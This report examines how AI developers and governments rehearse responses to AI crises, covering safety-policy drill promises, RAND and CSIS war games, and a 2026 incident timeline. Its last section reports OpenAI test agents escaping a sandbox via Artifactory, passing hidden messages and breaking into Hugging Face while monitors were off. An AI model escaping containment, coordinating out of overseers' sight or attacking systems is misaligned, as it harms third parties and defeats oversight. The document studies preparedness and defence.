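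Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly drastic measures against an AI system that resists control. Each step would need approval from a higher level than the last, up to national leaders for a shutdown of power supplies. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for such extreme measures because a false alarm would do so much damage. But he also suggests that operators may need standing orders to go ahead if they can't reach the people in charge. An ordinary communications failure could then lead to a catastrophic shutdown, so operators would have to practise telling such a failure from a real emergency.

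Rigid rules need a way to make exceptions, and the NRC's conditions for accepting a late declaration are a reasonable model. An AI company could let an executive override a trigger but require a written reason within the hour and a review by someone outside the company. The company would still need drills for the engineer on duty, which could be short, frequent and unannounced, and timed from when the reading first appears on a screen.

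## What frontier AI developers have promised and rehearsed

US nuclear plants must practise and report their scores, but frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to rehearse. They make their commitments in voluntary safety policies. METR, an independent evaluator, lists twelve companies that have published one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised exercises in their policies, but OpenAI later gave them a lower priority, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy does not mention them.

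### OpenAI's yearly drills

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI told its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that assesses dangerous capabilities, to call for safety drills, and recommended at least one a year. But the group could only recommend a drill. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, which the board could overrule. Executives could therefore reject a drill, even though their response to commercial pressure most needed testing. OpenAI also did not specify who had to attend, what to time, or whether it would publish the results.

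The framework included an emergency procedure worth rehearsing. If a severe risk developed quickly, staff could ask the committee for an urgent review, and its chair would coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. In OpenAI's worked example, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model still in training will reach a critical level of hacking ability within six months. The committee accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, the board does not object, and training stops until safeguards are in place. A useful drill would have included more difficulties, such as a chief executive who doubted the forecast or a competitor that released a similar model that week.

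Sixteen months later, OpenAI decided to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuously red-teaming and assessing safeguards, which it called "a more durable approach" (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Under its earlier schedule, OpenAI should have held at least one drill by then, but it is unclear whether it did. It kept the procedure for urgent reviews.

OpenAI's reasoning has some merit. It lists several ways it might judge its safeguards, including how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) and how well its monitoring staff meet their targets for catching misuse. Those would be real response times, collected all year, and would be more informative than results from an annual tabletop exercise. But OpenAI gives them only as examples, and they would measure the performance of the people who patch and monitor, not the executives.

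The 2025 framework still leaves executives with difficult decisions. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Executives would probably make these judgements while losing customers to the competitor, which is the kind of pressure the 2023 drills were supposed to test.

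OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, summarises the company's incident response plan. The plan has procedures for deciding whether something is an AI safety incident, rating its severity and notifying the right teams. The framework does not mention exercises, though the full plan may require them. After a real incident, OpenAI says it "may" hold a retrospective if one is needed, which is a weak commitment given the evidence that short after-action reviews improve performance. OpenAI does commit to reassessing the framework at least once every 12 months, a firmer commitment than it ever made to yearly drills.

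### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's promise was more specific. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company undertook to write procedures for incident scenarios and run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. It gave three examples:

- pausing training because a model has reached a dangerous level of capability
- responding to a security incident involving a model's weights
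- responding to a severe jailbreak or vulnerability in a model already in use, including by restricting access to it.

Rehearsing a pause tests institutional bias better than rehearsing a theft of weights, which mainly tests speed. When a pause is being considered, there may be no attacker and no visible harm, while the cost to the business is obvious. Anthropic also promised to set expectations among its staff about possible pauses, which is an easy way to reduce the pressure in advance. The policy did not specify how often the exercises would take place.

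An exercise could also have tested one of the policy's defaults. If Anthropic could not put a required safeguard in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could approve a temporary substitute. Among substitutes that met the safety criteria, Anthropic would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. This rule is sensible if the options are equally safe, but someone has to judge that during a crisis, and the rule gives that person a reason to decide that the least disruptive option is safe enough. Organisers could test this by offering players a mild measure that probably works and a disruptive one that almost certainly does.

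By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer included the promise to run exercises. It contains eight governance measures, including an anonymous channel for reporting violations and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. None of these measures is an exercise, and the rest of the policy does not mention any. The change log does not mention their removal. Anthropic probably dropped the promise when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, since its notes on the four later updates describe no such change.

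Anthropic may have moved the commitment elsewhere. It says its policy is not meant to cover every obligation, and it has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's AI transparency law, which took effect in January 2026. When it announced the framework, Anthropic said it covers protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents, but did not mention exercises. It also praised the law for ensuring that companies could not "quietly" abandon such transparency practices.

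Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists the company's public safety goals. As of October, these did not include rehearsing an incident, but Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap and does not itemise its planned security improvements. Its archive of completed and retired goals, *Previous goals* (2026), mentions "exercises", but the word refers to tests on deliberately misaligned models. So Anthropic removed a public promise to rehearse, but it may well still hold rehearsals.

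Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to an expert panel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic says it changed its commitment because, if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now commits to delaying its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it holds a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk but Anthropic has not yet matched them. It may also pause in other cases.

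The new rule makes rehearsal more useful. Under the 2025 policy, executives mainly had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Now they must also judge how far ahead of competitors they are, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. A company that wants to keep training has an incentive to believe its competitors are close behind. Organisers could test for this bias by adapting the launch-date experiment, varying how much revenue depends on the next model and comparing the teams' estimates of the lead.

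### What the developers are building instead

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has invested in continuous testing. It built an automated system that looks for ways around the safeguards against biological weapons, then compared it with a bug bounty, in which the company pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounty.

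This is better evidence than any that has come from developers' promises to run exercises, but Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covers eight questions about one kind of misuse. It measures only how quickly the company finds a weakness.

Two other Anthropic goals, both due by January 1, 2027, could speed up the early stages of a response. The company wants a system that investigates suspected attacks with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. It also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

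In the hypothetical theft of a model's weights, detection and recognition took nine of the 23 hours. Suppose monitoring of this kind cut the nine hours to one.

| | Before better monitoring | After better monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection and recognition | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| Escalation and decision | 13 hours | 13 hours |
| Execution | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| **Time to action** | **23 hours** | **15 hours** |
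| Saving if exercises halve escalation and decision | 6.5 hours (28%) | 6.5 hours (43%) |

Monitoring would save more time than exercises. But once it was in place, people would account for 13 of the remaining 15 hours, and halving those 13 hours would cut the total by 43%, compared with 28% without it. A developer that expects its monitoring to improve quickly therefore has more reason to practise escalation and decisions, provided that practice speeds them up. Evidence from other fields leaves it uncertain whether it does.

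One of Anthropic's projects is closer to a drill. The company built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, including work towards "air-gapped" operation, in which computers have no connection to outside networks. Anthropic says most of the effort went into running real workloads in these environments to find out how much productivity would be lost. An executive who knows how much isolation would slow work may be quicker to order it than one who has to guess during an attack. The prototypes don't test the decision to isolate systems, but they could make a later drill much more realistic.

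### What other developers have disclosed

The most direct public question about drills comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and grades AI companies on safety. In its *Survey Responses* (2025), published that July, companies could tick a box if they had held at least one full live emergency drill in the past 12 months. Only three companies answered the survey. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025).

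Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, ticked the box for a drill. OpenAI wrote its own answer, which described response plans, on-call staff and "playbooks" but no drill. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that Z.ai now reported having held a drill. The document's entries on the other seven companies don't mention one.

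| Developer | Exercises promised or reported | Scenario | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Recommended in 2023, given lower priority in 2025 | Foreseeable, fast-moving emergencies | At least yearly under the 2023 framework |
| Anthropic | Promised in its 2025 policy, absent from the July 2026 version | Pausing training, an incident involving weights, a severe jailbreak | Not specified |
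| Z.ai | Reported a full live drill in November 2025 | Not specified | At least one in 12 months |
| xAI | Reported testing model rollbacks and restrictions in July 2025, but no full drill | Not specified | At least one test of each in 12 months |
| Google DeepMind | Did not answer the July 2025 survey | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | Did not answer the July 2025 survey | Not specified | Not specified |

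None of the policies and survey answers behind this table includes a response time from an exercise or a fault that one uncovered.

If both of Z.ai's answers were accurate, it held its drill between the two surveys. The first survey may have prompted the drill, which would suggest that asking companies about drills has some effect. The company could also have interpreted the question differently the second time. It did not say what it rehearsed or how well the drill went.

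Published policies are also an unreliable measure of readiness, because the drills a developer promises may not match the ones it holds. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers credited Z.ai with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents but gave it a D- overall, partly because it has no published safety framework. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and has a detailed policy that no longer promises exercises.

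The July survey also asked about rollbacks, in which a company replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. xAI and Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that they could do this worldwide within 12 hours and had tested it in the past year. Such a test is an operational drill, but it covers only carrying out a rollback, not the decision to make one. OpenAI had carried out an actual rollback after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

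xAI did not tick the option for a formal emergency plan with a named incident commander and a duty roster that runs day and night. It reported four full-time technical staff on its safety teams, too few for a roster of that kind unless other staff joined it. So xAI had practised switching back to an older model but did not claim to have settled who would give the order.

In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. A facilitator could find out in a one-hour tabletop exercise by asking who can stop a release that the chief executive wants to continue, and then asking that person to show where the authority is written down.

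Meta's framework contains even less that the company could rehearse. It mentions "response protocols" among examples of possible safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Treatment* (2025), but does not commit Meta to a fixed set of measures.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute found few details about how the agreement works in practice, and its description does not mention joint exercises. The members could test the agreement with little effort if one sent the others a clearly labelled fake vulnerability late on a Friday and each recipient recorded how long the message took to reach somebody who could act on it.

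### Rehearsing the aftermath

Axios reported in October 2026 that executives were working through scenarios for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. OpenAI said it runs preparedness exercises, which suggests that it kept some rehearsal when it made drills a lower priority. But "preparedness" can mean stopping an incident or surviving the political reaction to it, and practicing one may not help much with the other.

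In a containment exercise, engineers and executives have to notice a theft, work out who is in charge and cut off access while the facts are still unclear. An exercise on political fallout starts after the harm, and its players are more likely to be lawyers, lobbyists and press officers, who practise answering a senator's questions, reassuring customers and opposing a hasty new law. Executives could become very good at the second kind without getting any faster at cutting off access.

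Practising the aftermath can still help. If practice halved the 24 hours the hypothetical company took to notify outsiders, the public would hear about the theft after 35 hours instead of 47. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also have deadlines to practise for. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Those deadlines cover only reporting, so a company could meet them and still take a week to contain the incident.

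If an exercise rewards players for limiting damage to the company's reputation, they may learn to protect the company by waiting for certainty before they tell anyone, or by describing a theft as an "unauthorised access event". Organisers can reduce this risk by giving some players the roles of regulator, customer and victim, and by asking those players afterwards what they needed to know and when they found out.

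It is unclear whether any frontier developer has published response times or an after-action report from an exercise. Companies can legitimately keep some of this secret, because a list of faults would help an attacker. Anthropic gives a similar reason for redacting its roadmap. But a developer could, without revealing where the faults were, publish how many drills it held, whether it announced them in advance, the median time for each stage, and how many of the faults it found were still unfixed after 90 days.

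The misrecorded drill at Point Beach showed that outsiders would also need some assurance that the reported times were accurate. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. It could let these evaluators choose the date of a drill, start the clock at the first log entry and check the reported times against the logs.

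## What government exercises on AI crises have found

Governments, and the research institutes that run exercises for them, have published far more about their AI exercises than developers have. Their reports describe where players hesitated and what players wished they had. There is much less evidence on whether the exercises speed up decisions.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for such exercises in the United States. It examined three scenarios: an AI system escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It called for regular drills to test whether the response would work in a real crisis, and for agreed triggers for activating the government's emergency plans. The best-documented exercises since then have been tabletops and war games rather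 than drills.

### When the dangerous model is the government's own

RAND Europe ran three tabletop exercises for senior officials, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

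The crisis began with criminals using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. FlowGPT was a fictional frontier model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. In the first turn, the government had some leverage because a single company controlled the model. In the second turn, a competitor's model appeared with equal capabilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government then had no company it could pressure to withdraw the model, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

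In all three countries, officials struggled to decide when the attacks stopped being a routine problem for the cyber agencies and became a national crisis. They had no agreed threshold, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. That debate belongs to the recognition stage of a response, and holding it in cabinet takes up ministers' time. A duty officer with a written definition could settle the question in minutes.

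The definition would be difficult to write. The officials had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't tell which attacks mattered most, and a threshold based on damage might come too late. They also had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so a threshold based on its abilities would depend on the developer's own account of its risks, and the developer stood to lose from such a threshold.

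The officials made agreed thresholds a priority for future planning. This is sensible given the difficulties they had, but it doesn't show how much time a threshold would save. To find that out, organisers would have to give a threshold to some groups and not to others.

FlowGPT's status as a "national champion" made the decision harder as well as slower. To act against the developer, the government had to admit its own failure of oversight and accept the political and economic damage of opposing a strategic asset. If a foreign company had made the model, the cyberattacks would have been just as harmful, but the government would have had less to lose by stopping them. RAND Europe deserves credit for building this institutional bias into the scenario when it could easily have chosen a foreign developer.

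The exercise can't show how strong the bias was. Between the two turns, the organisers changed the developer, the safeguards and the way people got hold of the model, and any of these changes could explain a difference in how the officials behaved. A cleaner test would keep the first turn and change only who owned FlowGPT.

Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could also use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information from developers in a crisis. A ministry would have to write the requirement to share information into the contract beforehand, while the developer still wants the money.

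### Where players stalled in RAND's American games

RAND, in the United States, uses the same method for a much larger series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could match people at every intellectual task. Its AGI centre has run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. In a typical game, ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the US president's most senior security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis and they discuss what to recommend. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

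Four after-action reports, all titled *Infinite Potential*, cover 27 games. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a race with China to build AGI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The fourth, RAND's report on "societal warfare", describes a foreign campaign to exploit public anger over AI.

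| Scenario | Games | Questions that held players up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Are the claims about AGI true, and how much time is left? |
| Robot Insurgency | 4, with 50 players | Who is attacking, and what can the government shut down? |
| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 players | Should the government restrict AI models or pursue the people who misuse them? |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | Is this protest, foreign influence or an attack? |

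Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own, which have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

All four groups got stuck on who was to blame, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had attacked, players wanted to mobilise quickly to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread.

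Players partly got round this by identifying measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. This may be the most useful result in the series for speeding up responses, because a government could make these measures its default, rehearse them in operational drills, and carry them out while analysts were still looking for the culprit.

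The second obstacle was carrying out a shutdown. Every group wanted to switch off machines that might be infected, but players doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to coordinate with the companies that built and ran them. To decide what to disconnect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which does not rank individual facilities such as pumping stations.

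In the hypothetical theft of a model's weights, carrying out the decision took only one of the 23 hours. In a national shutdown, it could easily be the longest step. Saving an hour in the president's meeting would then make little difference. Only an operational drill on a real system would show how long the shutdown takes.

The Societal Warfare games come closest to a finding about speed. In seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026, China ran an influence campaign that exploited fears about AI safety and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify the culprit and choose a response "within useful time frames". They also concluded that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies, much as Manchester's fire crews waited for news from the police. But RAND wrote the timetable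 for the crisis, so the games show only that players were slow relative to that timetable.

Players in Two Moonshots first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company said it had reached AGI and wanted government support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. A government facing a tight deadline can act faster because it skips the checks that might have shown the deadline was wrong.

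In Viral Uplift, players gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. These measures would speed up detection, the stage that tabletop exercises leave out.

Not all the players were people who would face a real crisis. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 had nine junior analysts and only one person with government experience. Societal Warfare included law students. Reassuringly, the question of blame came up in every Robot Insurgency group, including one made up entirely of current and former officials.

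### Exercises with companies, Congress and NATO

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two AI tabletop exercises in 2024 with companies, other federal agencies and international partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises covered a multi-stage security incident involving an AI system. Participants examined their own response plans and looked for information that companies and governments could share.

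CISA used the lessons to write a playbook for collaborating on AI security incidents. It tested a draft in the second exercise with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, then published the playbook in January 2025. The most likely gain is faster notification, since companies that know whom to tell and what to tell them should report incidents sooner. CISA's account of the exercises includes no response times and no later use of the playbook in a real incident.

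On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played a war game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names five members who took part, three Republicans and two Democrats. The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began so participants could speak candidly.

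The game was set in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan. US intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need. The lawmakers played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says the designers trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

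Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight railways. The other five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

Over three moves, the lawmakers spread their defences widely and the AI agent attacked the gaps. It first disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days. It then also attacked the commercial software and services that connect shippers, carriers and terminals, and finally the data that AI logistics systems use to schedule cargo. The designers measured China's success mainly by how much it delayed the American deployment.

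The rules made some of this almost inevitable. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the attacker could see where the defenders had put theirs. If the defenders put two on every target, the attacker could win four targets by putting five on each. No other defence would do better, because the four weakest targets would never hold more than eight tokens in total, and the attacker could win all four with 12 more than that. Letting the attacker see the defence is reasonable, because real attackers also look for weak points, but it means the lawmakers' losses are weak evidence of how well they chose.

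CSIS concludes that the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, and notes that the agent's moves resembled those of Volt Typhoon and Silk Typhoon, two real Chinese hacking groups. But we should expect an agent trained on past Chinese operations to repeat them. The result would be more convincing if an agent trained only on operations up to 2023 predicted later ones. Without such a test, the agent could prepare players better for past campaigns than for future ones.

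A big advantage of an AI opponent for research is that it can play the same scenario hundreds of times. CSIS wants Congress to fund more games of this type and to test draft laws against an AI attacker. CSIS runs such games itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but testing draft laws suits lawmakers well. Their job is to pass laws and budgets before a cyberattack, not to direct the response, and they could rehearse that job directly by seeing which clauses of a bill an attacker can get around.

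A 2026 military exercise came closer to comparing experienced teams with less experienced ones. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, describes NATO and Ukrainian teams in three scenarios that combined AI with cyberattacks and other disruption. The NATO teams won narrowly, defending critical infrastructure in two of the three. But a German officer who heads a military centre for digitalisation judged that the Ukrainians worked faster, solved problems more creatively and had stronger AI skills.

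Ukraine has faced Russian cyberattacks throughout a real war, so this fits the view that experience makes people quicker. But it is one officer's judgement, and the teams differed in much more than experience.

### Which countries have rehearsed, and what China has planned

The exercises described so far involved officials from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, as well as NATO and Ukrainian teams. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August 2026. Seven of them had "relatively stable arrangements" for sharing information about AI risks across borders and exercising together. A country could reach that level only if it had taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since January 2024.

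The true number may be higher than seven. A country that joined such an exercise but had no agreement to share information, and had issued no joint warnings or guidance, would fall below the cut-off. The researchers relied on public documents, such as the exercise reports of APCERT, a network of computer emergency teams in Asia and the Pacific, so they could have missed exercises that governments did not disclose. But the criterion doesn't specify how large a part AI must play, so a cyber drill with one AI-generated email might qualify.

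The count of seven also excludes exercises that a country holds alone. The comparison covers those under a different heading, where a country can earn a high rating by handling a real AI incident without having rehearsed one, so readers can't tell from the ratings how many countries have held exercises alone.

China has added AI to its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* traces the change to a national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response, and rebuilding.

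In September 2025, a national standards committee applied these phases to companies that offer generative AI services. Its guide sorts security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. It also recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and tells companies to assess their own response after an emergency.

The severity levels address a problem much like the one that delayed the European officials, although they apply to companies and not to a cabinet deciding whether the country is in crisis. A company could test the levels in a short exercise by asking each of 20 duty officers to rate the same ten incident descriptions. If half call an incident severe and half call it minor, the levels will cause the arguments they were supposed to prevent.

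*Frontier Safety Policies* criticizes the rules for dealing mainly with harmful content and security faults and much less with catastrophes. It mainly proposes that developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous capability. It compares these commitments to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. A government that accepted this argument would still want to know that its plans for responding to an incident worked.

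### How much of the result the designers supplied

Designers must decide how a fictional AI behaves, and their choice can settle the outcome before anyone plays. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, runs tabletop exercises in which one participant plays the AI and draws its goals at random from a set that includes safe and dangerous ones. One player has described two of these games. In the first, the US government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent, and it led an international agreement to pause development; the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily.

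The two games don't show that a pause works only if the United States leads it. The player's explanation was that China has much less leverage, which is plausible but was an assumption made in playing the game. The AI's goals were also drawn at random and may have differed between the games. With only one game of each type, nobody can tell whether luck or leverage explains the results.

Running many more games would reduce the effect of luck but not of the designers' assumptions. Intelligence Rising, a game about how competition over AI might develop, ran for almost four years from September 2020. Its three lead facilitators later drew lessons from 43 games, with an independent interviewer questioning them. Forty-three games are a far better basis for conclusions than two, and the interviewer may have made it harder for the facilitators to remember only what suited them. But they had also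 refereed the games they were interpreting, and a referee who believes that racing to build AI ends badly may well influence the game towards that result.

RAND told notetakers in its four Robot Insurgency games to record the issues that players struggled with, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they thought someone should write, including any that the discussion only implied. The games produced seven issues, seven capabilities and five plans. The notetaking instructions influenced these findings because they directed attention to what the government lacks. Notetakers were much less likely to record that an existing arrangement would have been good enough, or to work out which of the 12 proposed capabilities and plans would save the most time.

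The research team also emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large, even though nobody knows how it might happen. Donors to RAND's AGI centre include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. An extreme scenario is still a good way to find gaps in a plan, as long as nobody treats the game as evidence that the scenario is likely.

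Some gaps came up in several exercises. Officials in Europe and players in Two Moonshots had trouble checking what AI companies told them, and players in both Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare struggled to work out who was attacking. This repetition is weaker evidence than it would be from independent exercises, because all of them used RAND's method and Gregory Smith is an author of all four American reports.

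The most reliable findings are the ones that people can check outside the game, such as whether a government has a written threshold for an AI crisis and whether anyone has the authority to order a data centre offline. A civil servant could confirm either with a few phone calls. Findings about how players would respond to a rogue AI that refuses to communicate are much more speculative, because they depend on how the designers imagined the AI.

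### Testing whether any of it makes governments faster

The Robot Insurgency games had no comparison group, and Smith and colleagues report no decision times. Each of the four groups was new to the scenario, so none could show an improvement, and the organisers adjusted the scenario slightly between games. Timing the discussions would not have revealed much, because a two-hour meeting ends on schedule whether or not the group has decided anything. With 16 players, each person can speak for at most seven and a half minutes on average, and briefings reduce that further.

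RAND's plans for future games could produce better evidence. Smith and colleagues suggest running the same scenario again with players who can quickly trace an attack to its source, or who have a ready-made response plan. RAND could measure how much time the plan saved by randomly choosing which groups received it and letting each group continue until it agreed on a recommendation.

RAND has already run hundreds of games, so it could plausibly run enough to test whether an agreed threshold for a national crisis speeds decisions. Suppose that 100 groups had a threshold and 100 did not, and that 80% of the first set and 50% of the second settled on a response within half an hour. The margin of error on that gap of 30 percentage points would be about 13 points. At 12 players a game, RAND would need 2,400 people, so it would have to recruit officials and analysts rather than rely on cabinet members.

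Some of the games should be false alarms, with ordinary criminals behind the attacks, to check that the threshold doesn't just make players quicker to declare a crisis.

None of this would show whether practice itself helps. To test that, organisers would have to invite some groups back six months later and give them a new crisis alongside groups that had never played. The returning players would already know the format, so a few of the newcomers should first play a game about something unrelated, such as a flood.

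## How long the AI incidents of 2026 took to recognise, contain and disclose

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 left records detailed enough to establish a timeline. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Both records cover detection and recognition, which tabletop exercises usually skip.

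### Hugging Face: five and a half hours or 54 days

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out through Artifactory, a program that supplied their software packages and which they also used as a message board. Most of the times below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

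| Time (UTC) | Event | Time until OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | About 54 days |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | About 22 days |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident, and take Artifactory offline later that day | 13.9 days |
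| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again after the test restarts | 11.7 days |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face's live systems | 8.5 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it | 3 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises another alert | 5.6 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test | – |
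| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | – |

OpenAI acted five and a half hours after the last alert, but nearly eight weeks after someone at the company first saw the behaviour. The longer figure is a little unfair, because the agents seen in May were in different runs and the July attack used a different flaw in Artifactory. The alert of 27 June is a better starting point, since it concerned an ExploitGym test and responders understood much of what it meant. OpenAI acted about 22 days after that alert.

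### Where OpenAI lost the time

Monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons or said who could have overruled them.

Eight days later, the leaders responsible for the next incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The responders of 27 June had known, as had the team that saw the board in May, but it is unclear whom either group told. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the attack. The most likely cause is an unclear threshold for escalation, because OpenAI is now writing severity levels that specify which behaviours staff must escalate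 and clarifying who may stop a run. These changes are only indirect evidence, since companies often rewrite many procedures after a disaster, including some that worked.

An exercise could have exposed this fault if it had included researchers as well as the security team. Organisers could have shown both groups a log of agents leaving each other notes and asked whether the behaviour was an incident and whom they would call.

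Staff responded quickly on 5 July but treated the problem as an ordinary fault. They took Artifactory offline the same day, blocked the flaw they had found, rebuilt the system and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight. Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidents and adversaries applies here, because restarting is a good default after an accident but a poor one when an AI system is trying to escape. More practice at that default would only have made the restart faster.

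Between 8 and 19 July, the main problem was missing monitoring. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It says the system it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors' detection of such behaviour after the incident. On-call staff had also received an alert in June and let the test continue.

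Rehearsing how to respond to an alert would not have helped, because no alert came. An operational drill might have revealed that gap if someone had planted a fake message board in a test and waited to see who noticed.

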